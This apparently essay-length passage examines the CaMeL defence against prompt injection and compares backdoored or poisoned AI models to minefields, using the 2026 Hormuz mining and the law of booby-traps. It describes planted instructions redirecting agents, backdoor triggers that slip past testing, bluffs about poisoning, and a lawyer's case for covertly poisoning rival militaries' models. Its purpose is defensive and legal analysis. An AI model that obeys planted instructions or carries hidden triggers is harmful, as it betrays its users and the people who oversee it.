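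A well-designed agent can set these limits separately for each request. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, a system that keeps planted text from controlling what an agent does. It uses two language models. One sees the user's request but none of the outside documents, and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The other reads the documents and extracts information from them, but can't use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and passes information between the steps.

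Suppose a user asks the agent to send an invoice to the accountant whose address is in the notes from Tuesday's meeting. The first model writes a program that opens the notes, has the second model find the address, and sends the invoice there. If the notes also contain an instruction to delete all the user's files, the agent doesn't delete them, because the program has no step that deletes files.

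An attacker could still replace the accountant's address with their own. To deal with this, the interpreter tags every piece of information. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the tags record where the information came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the tags against the owner's security rules. If the new address doesn't belong to anyone allowed to read the invoice, the interpreter does not send the invoice.

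Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted text in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while keeping comparable performance, but it still lost about one in 12 of the tasks the ordinary agent could do. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of cooperating agents, predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

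The guarantee covers the agent's actions and not the truth of what it reads. Planted text can still make the second model give a false summary, which the user may believe. Someone also has to write the security rules, and a rule that is too loose will let an attack through. The design suits tasks whose steps are clear from the request, but not tasks like "do whatever this email asks", where the outside text determines the steps.

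CaMeL also trusts the model that writes the program. If that model has a backdoor triggered by a company name in the user's own request, the model could write the attacker's command into the program. The interpreter would then stop the command only if it broke one of the owner's rules.

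## How far the comparison with minefields holds

Armies and navies use mines for *area denial*, which means making ground or water too dangerous for an opponent to use, without having to occupy it. A suspected backdoor can similarly make people avoid tasks that are mostly safe. But mines and poisoned models differ in where the danger is, who sets it off and how the owner can remove it.

### How mines deny an area

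A land mine explodes when a person or vehicle touches it or comes close enough. A sea mine explodes on contact or when a sensor detects a ship. A booby-trap injures someone who touches a harmless-looking object or does something that seems safe, such as opening a door. In each case the victim sets off the weapon, so the person who laid it can leave.

A few mines can close a large area if nobody knows where they are. Suppose ten mines lie in a channel 40 kilometres wide, roughly the width of the Strait of Hormuz at its narrowest, and each endangers ships across a strip 100 metres wide. At least 97.5% of the channel is safe, and a captain with a map could cross without risk. Without a map, a ship that crosses at a random point has about a 2.5% chance of hitting a mine. If 60 ships cross this way in a day, there is a 78% chance that at least one hits a mine.

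The real strait became a test of this in 2026. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through it before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran was soon suspected of mining the strait, and estimates of the number of mines varied widely.

| Month in 2026 | Source of the figure | Number of mines |
|---|---|---|
| March | Intelligence sources | About 10 |
| March | CNN | A few dozen |
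| June | International Maritime Organization | About 80 in the main shipping lanes |
| August | US officials | 11 found |

The March figures come from Hilotin's *Hormuz Strait tensions*, and the June figure comes from *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes* (Wittels, Smith and Longley, 2026). The August figure is less certain because its source, *Only 11 Out of 200 Mine-Like Objects Found in Hormuz Were Actual* (2026), is a summary of an Axios report published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The June and August figures may also cover different parts of the strait.

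Hilotin puts the price of a sea mine at $35,000, so 80 would cost $2.8 million. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026), citing a Financial Times report, says war-risk insurance for a typical supertanker could reach about $10 million, up to ten times the pre-war level. Insuring one tanker could cost more than three times as much as all 80 mines. But the insurance also covers missiles and drones, and the price of the mines excludes the boats and crews that lay them. Hilotin also compares the $35,000 with a $20 billion insurance programme, but the $20 billion is presumably the cover on offer, not money spent.

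US forces took four and a half months to clear the two main transit routes (Kazianis, 2026, *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear*). If Sputnik's figures are right, only about one in 18 of the suspicious objects they located was a mine. Intertanko, a trade group for tanker owners, welcomed the clearance but warned that it was "not sufficient on its own" to restore normal shipping (Schuler, 2026, *INTERTANKO*). By early September, maritime authorities had confirmed no mine strikes.

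Minefields can cost more than the low price of a mine suggests. *Anti-personnel mines* (Droege and Brehm, 2025) cites a 1996 study of 26 conflicts for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The study found that minefields take a lot of time and money to lay, maintain and clear, and that troops with the right equipment can breach them fairly quickly, so they are effective only when someone is ready to fire on the people crossing them.

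### The case for the comparison

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, makes a similar argument about cost in *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025). He wants the United States to poison the training data of rival militaries, and argues that poisoning is cheap while finding and fixing it is expensive. He also argues that an army that distrusts its targeting software may go back to slower human decisions, in which case the poisoning would have worked even if the software rarely failed.

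Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, describes a strategy he calls *random drop*, which is even closer to area denial. The attacker tries to make a military AI system commit enough errors, of any kind, that its owner withdraws it. Kwik considers this easier than causing a particular error, and very effective at getting a system off the battlefield.

These are arguments about what poisoning could do, and neither article reports a case in which an army withdrew a system. Conti also says the most reliable method would be to recruit an engineer from the other side, which he calls the most difficult and riskiest option. That is hard to reconcile with calling the weapon cheap. Poison may be cheap to make, but an attacker would also have to get it into the right military model.

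Still, AI tasks are like minefields in that a few dangers can cast doubt on many safe cases. Almost all of the hypothetical coding assistant's untrusted requests were safe, just as almost all of the channel with ten mines is safe.

### Searching for something without a location

A mine has a location even if nobody knows it. In April, US officials said that Iran might not have recorded where it put all its mines, and that some might have drifted, according to *Iran 'unable to locate' some mines in Strait of Hormuz* in The Indian Express. Searchers could still cover the seabed strip by strip.

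Suppose a channel has a 50% chance of containing mines, and a sweep would detect them nine times out of ten if they were there. After one sweep that finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%. A second clean sweep lowers it to 1% and a third to 0.1%, provided that the sweeps don't all miss the same kind of mine.

A trigger is hidden among all the inputs that someone could give the model. If it is a random string, a million clean tests on ordinary prompts barely lower the 50% figure. Searching the training data or the model's weights is more like sweeping a channel for mines, because both are finite. But a model's owner rarely knows how often a scanner would detect an unfamiliar backdoor, so they can't say how much a clean scan should lower the figure.

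An attacker may have a better record of a backdoor's trigger than a navy has of its mines, because the trigger fits on one line and doesn't drift. That record may still be incomplete, since some backdoored models also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger.

### Who sets it off

Anti-personnel mines can't distinguish a soldier from a child. Droege and Brehm cite 833 deaths and injuries from factory-made ones in 2023, the most since 2011. Civilians were 84% of that year's casualties from all mines and other leftover explosives.

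Some sea mines are more selective. Hilotin describes an Iranian model that detects a ship's acoustic signature before it launches a warhead. But a backdoor can be even more selective, affecting only requests that mention one company.

The comparison with mines fits some backdoors much better than others. A backdoor that needs a rare string from the attacker resembles an explosive that a soldier fires by cable or radio. Droege and Brehm explain that the legal definition of a mine excludes such weapons because the victim doesn't set them off. A backdoor with an ordinary trigger, such as a firm's name in its own file paths, is closer to a booby-trap, because the firm can set it off itself.

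A mine also explodes only once, whereas a backdoor still works after someone has triggered it. This helps the attacker, but each use gives the owner another chance to notice and record the trigger.

### Copies and the attacker's own side

Mining a second channel takes more mines, but a backdoor is copied along with the poisoned model, without further work by the attacker. Kwik warns that all the machines in a military fleet may run on the same base model, so one trigger could affect all of them.

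Both weapons can harm the side that uses them. Rigzone's *Mines Across Hormuz Would Create Lethal Barrier* points out that mining Hormuz would also block Iran's own ships, and the ICRC study found that anti-personnel mines had injured friendly troops. Similarly, poison on a public website can end up in a model built by the attacker's own allies. The attacker knows what the poison looks like and can filter it out of their own data, but can't protect everyone else without revealing it.

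Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, writes in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that civilian and military developers share and reuse datasets. Poisoned data meant for an army could therefore affect hospitals or aid agencies. A sea mine can also drift into the wrong channel, but it doesn't multiply the way poisoned data does when developers copy a dataset.

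### Clearing, replacing and going around

The biggest weakness in the comparison is probably that an owner can roll back or retrain a model, whereas a minefield is useful largely because the other side has no substitute for the ground or strait it blocks.

Ships in Hormuz had a partial substitute. By late June, they were using one channel along the coast of Oman and another near Iran, and exports from the region had recovered to about 80% of their pre-war level, according to Wittels and colleagues. The estimated 80 mines were still in the main lanes between the two channels. But Intertanko said these routes couldn't handle the 60 ships a day it expected, according to The Maritime Executive's *JMIC Warns of Confirmed Mine in Hormuz as Uncertainties Continue*.

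A company that distrusts one model can similarly switch to a competitor's. Switching works less well if both developers trained on the same poisoned source, or if the company has built its products around the first model.

Clearance can also be temporary. On 30 August, US forces struck launchers that they said were about to fire new mines into the strait. A developer who retrains on fresh web data runs a similar risk, because the attacker may have posted more poisoned data. Old copies of a poisoned open-weight model can also remain in use for years, since nobody can recall every download.

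The time it takes to remove the danger matters more in a war. Caitlin Talmadge of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted by Rigzone, says that clearing naval mines is almost impossible under fire. Most companies can repair a model in peaceful conditions, but an army that discovers a backdoor in the first week of a war may have to choose between using a suspect system and doing without it.

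### Patches as mines

An adversarial patch comes closest to a mine because it stays where someone put it. It can affect any vehicle with vulnerable software that passes in front of it, and the person who put it up doesn't have to return.

A patch is much easier to clear than a mine, because people can see it and peel it off without risking their lives. It is also harmless to human drivers and, in the tests by Wang and colleagues, to most of the commercial cars.

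Some patches move. Kwik imagines someone handing out patterned bags at a market so that an automated gun misclassifies the shoppers as enemies. This is worse than a mine in at least one respect, because the danger moves with people who don't know they are carrying it.

### Bluffing

Suspected mines can deter people even if they don't exist. On 12 March, Iran's deputy foreign minister denied that his country had laid any in Hormuz, according to Ta Nea's *Ιράν* (2026). The same week, Britain's defence secretary said it was increasingly clear that Iran was laying them, while his American counterpart saw no clear evidence.

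In April, Iran published a chart that marked the main lanes through the Strait of Hormuz as a "danger zone" because of possible mines, and told ships to use a route that its own forces controlled. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Publishes Redrawn Traffic Scheme for Strait of Hormuz* (2026) noted that nobody had verified the mines. *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reported that by November Iran's Revolutionary Guards were announcing mine strikes daily, but naval experts doubted the claims. The threat of missiles and drones also kept ships away, so it is hard to say how much of the effect came from fear of mines.

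A simple calculation shows why a doubtful claim can work. Let c be the chance that the claim is true and h the chance of harm if it is. The risk is c · h, so someone with a tolerance of τ should stay away when

c > τ / h

In the channel with ten mines, h is 2.5%. A shipowner who accepts a risk of 1 in 10,000 per crossing should stay away unless they are at least 99.6% sure that the claim is false.

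The same calculation is less favourable to someone who falsely claims to have poisoned a model. In the coding-assistant example, an owner who looked only at the average failure rate for database work would ignore the claim, even though the backdoor was real. The bluff is stronger if the attacker could choose when the model fails. If a military system would fail half the time when an opponent showed it the trigger, the owner would have to be 99.98% sure that no backdoor existed to stay within the same tolerance.

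A bluff is more convincing when part of it can be confirmed. In June, the Joint Maritime Information Center, which advises ships in the region, confirmed the position of one mine near the route along Oman, which added to shipowners' fears about other mines. Similarly, someone who had planted one backdoor in a model could publish its trigger and claim to have planted 20 more. The model's owner could confirm the first but would struggle to disprove the others.

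A competitor might also make such a claim to win customers, much as Iran's chart directed ships to its own route. But Iran was thought to have thousands of mines and had missiles to back up its threats. An anonymous person with no record of poisoning anything would be easier to dismiss.

### Booby-trap law and malicious code

Protocol II of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons contains the main treaty rules on booby-traps. It defines a booby-trap as a device or material designed or adapted to kill or injure, which works unexpectedly when a person approaches a harmless-looking object or does something apparently safe.

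White argues in *Tripwires to Trojans* (Articles of War, 2025) that malicious code can meet this definition. Code isn't a physical device, but he says that the law's purpose is to prevent harm, and that lawyers already treat destructive cyber operations as attacks. One of his examples is code that cuts the power to life-support machines.

White writes about malicious code in general, such as infected attachments and software updates, and doesn't discuss AI models. Applying his argument to backdoors in those models is an inference, and it works for only some of them. Suppose someone trained a hospital's model to recommend a fatal dose whenever a common drug appeared in a patient's notes. The attacker would have designed the backdoor to kill, and the doctor would have done something apparently safe. His argument wouldn't cover a backdoor that makes a chatbot write gibberish, because nobody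 designed it to injure anyone.

One of the protocol's bans couldn't apply to a model even if "device" included software, because it covers harmless-looking portable objects built to contain explosives. In *Booby-traps and "Apparently Harmless" Portable Objects* (Articles of War, 2025), Gary Pattison, a Canadian military lawyer, reads it as a ban on explosives that imitate civilian objects, such as toys or watches.

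White identifies several places where the rules fit code badly:

- Spread. A booby-trap stays where someone puts it, but code can move between military and civilian networks. A commander may be unable to keep it aimed at a military target.
- Protected objects. The protocol forbids attaching booby-traps to things like medical equipment. White thinks that malware in a hospital's update server does the same thing, but "attachment" is a poor description of it.
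- Records and removal. The parties to a war must record where they put booby-traps and remove them afterward. For code, White suggests recording hashes, network addresses and digital signatures, but governments often keep these secret.
- Attribution. Tracing malicious code to its source often takes months, if anyone can do it at all.

For a poisoned model, the equivalent of a minefield map would presumably be a record of the poisoned documents and the trigger. A minefield map helps people avoid the mines, but publishing this record could be dangerous because anyone could use the trigger to attack unrepaired copies of the model.

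White wants governments to declare that "device" includes software, to review such weapons before using them, and to build in kill switches or time limits. Kill switches and time limits suit ordinary malware better than a backdoor, which is spread through a model's weights and has no obvious off switch. Time limits aren't fully reliable in mines either. Droege and Brehm warn that some self-destructing mines fail to destroy themselves.

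White also proposes a definition of a "cyber booby-trap" that includes code that could harm property or essential systems. This would cover many more backdoors than the treaty's phrase "designed to kill or injure". But his definition looks like a new rule, although he says reinterpreting the existing ones would be enough.

### Who is responsible for a misled weapon

Kwik deals with AI directly. If a patterned sticker makes an automated weapon fire on a bus, either the weapon's owner or the opponent who made the sticker could be legally responsible for the attack. Under the law of war, whoever carries out an attack must check the target, weigh the expected harm to civilians and take precautions. Kwik worries that if the law is unclear, each side will leave these duties to the other.

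His answer depends on what the opponent intended or could foresee.

| What the opponent wants | Does it count as the opponent's attack? |
|---|---|
| The weapon hits its owner's forces | Yes |
| The weapon hits civilians | Yes, and it is unlawful |
| The weapon wastes its shots on anything else | Yes, if the opponent can foresee injury or damage |
| The weapon overlooks the opponent's soldiers | Usually not, though a broad reading could include it |
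| The weapon makes errors of any kind | Depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 guide to the law of armed conflict, puts more weight on intent. If the opponent foresees that a weapon will strike indiscriminately but doesn't intend it to, the manual suggests the attacker's duties stay with the owner. Kwik would transfer them to the opponent, because even a careful owner may be unable to detect the interference before it takes effect. The owner would still have to monitor the system and protect it against attacks they could reasonably identify.

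By this test, ordinary poisoning is less likely than a backdoor to count as an attack. Someone who poisons data usually can't foresee when or where an army will use the model, and the army has time to test it, whereas someone with a backdoor trigger can choose when to use it and often what the model will do. Kwik expects owners to test for poisoning, which is reasonable when the poisoning causes a general loss of accuracy, but much less so when it creates a backdoor that ordinary tests can't find.

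Random drop, the strategy most like laying a minefield, often falls on the less regulated side of this line. Someone who lays mines has to record them and remove them later, but degrading a rival's model so that its owner will stop using it may not count as an attack. Even then, Kwik says, some general duties to protect civilians would still apply during a war.

### Poisoning before a war

Those duties begin only when an armed conflict does. White argues in *Year Ahead 2026* that this is the most serious gap, because states have the most reason to poison data years before any fighting. If a poisoned system kills someone during a later war, the law of war covers the use of that system but not the earlier poisoning. Human rights law may cover some cases, but it has limited force across borders and depends on knowing who was responsible.

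White suggests looking to the Martens Clause, an old treaty provision under which basic principles of humanity still protect people where no specific rule applies. He concedes that most lawyers think the clause applies only in armed conflict, and that it wouldn't provide precise rules anyway. He also says poison can be impossible to remove fully, though an owner who can identify it can still retrain the model.

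Conti sees the period before a war as an opportunity for poisoning, and argues that US law allows it as a covert action if the president approves and Congress is notified. He would voluntarily follow the principles of the law of war by poisoning only military systems and choosing triggers that occur only in clearly military situations.

Those limits would be easier to keep with an agent inside a military laboratory than with poison on the open web, where the attacker can't control who collects it. Even an insider might not be able to predict everything the model would learn. Training GPT-4o on insecure code also changed its answers about marriage, and a targeting system could similarly pick up side effects its attacker never intended.
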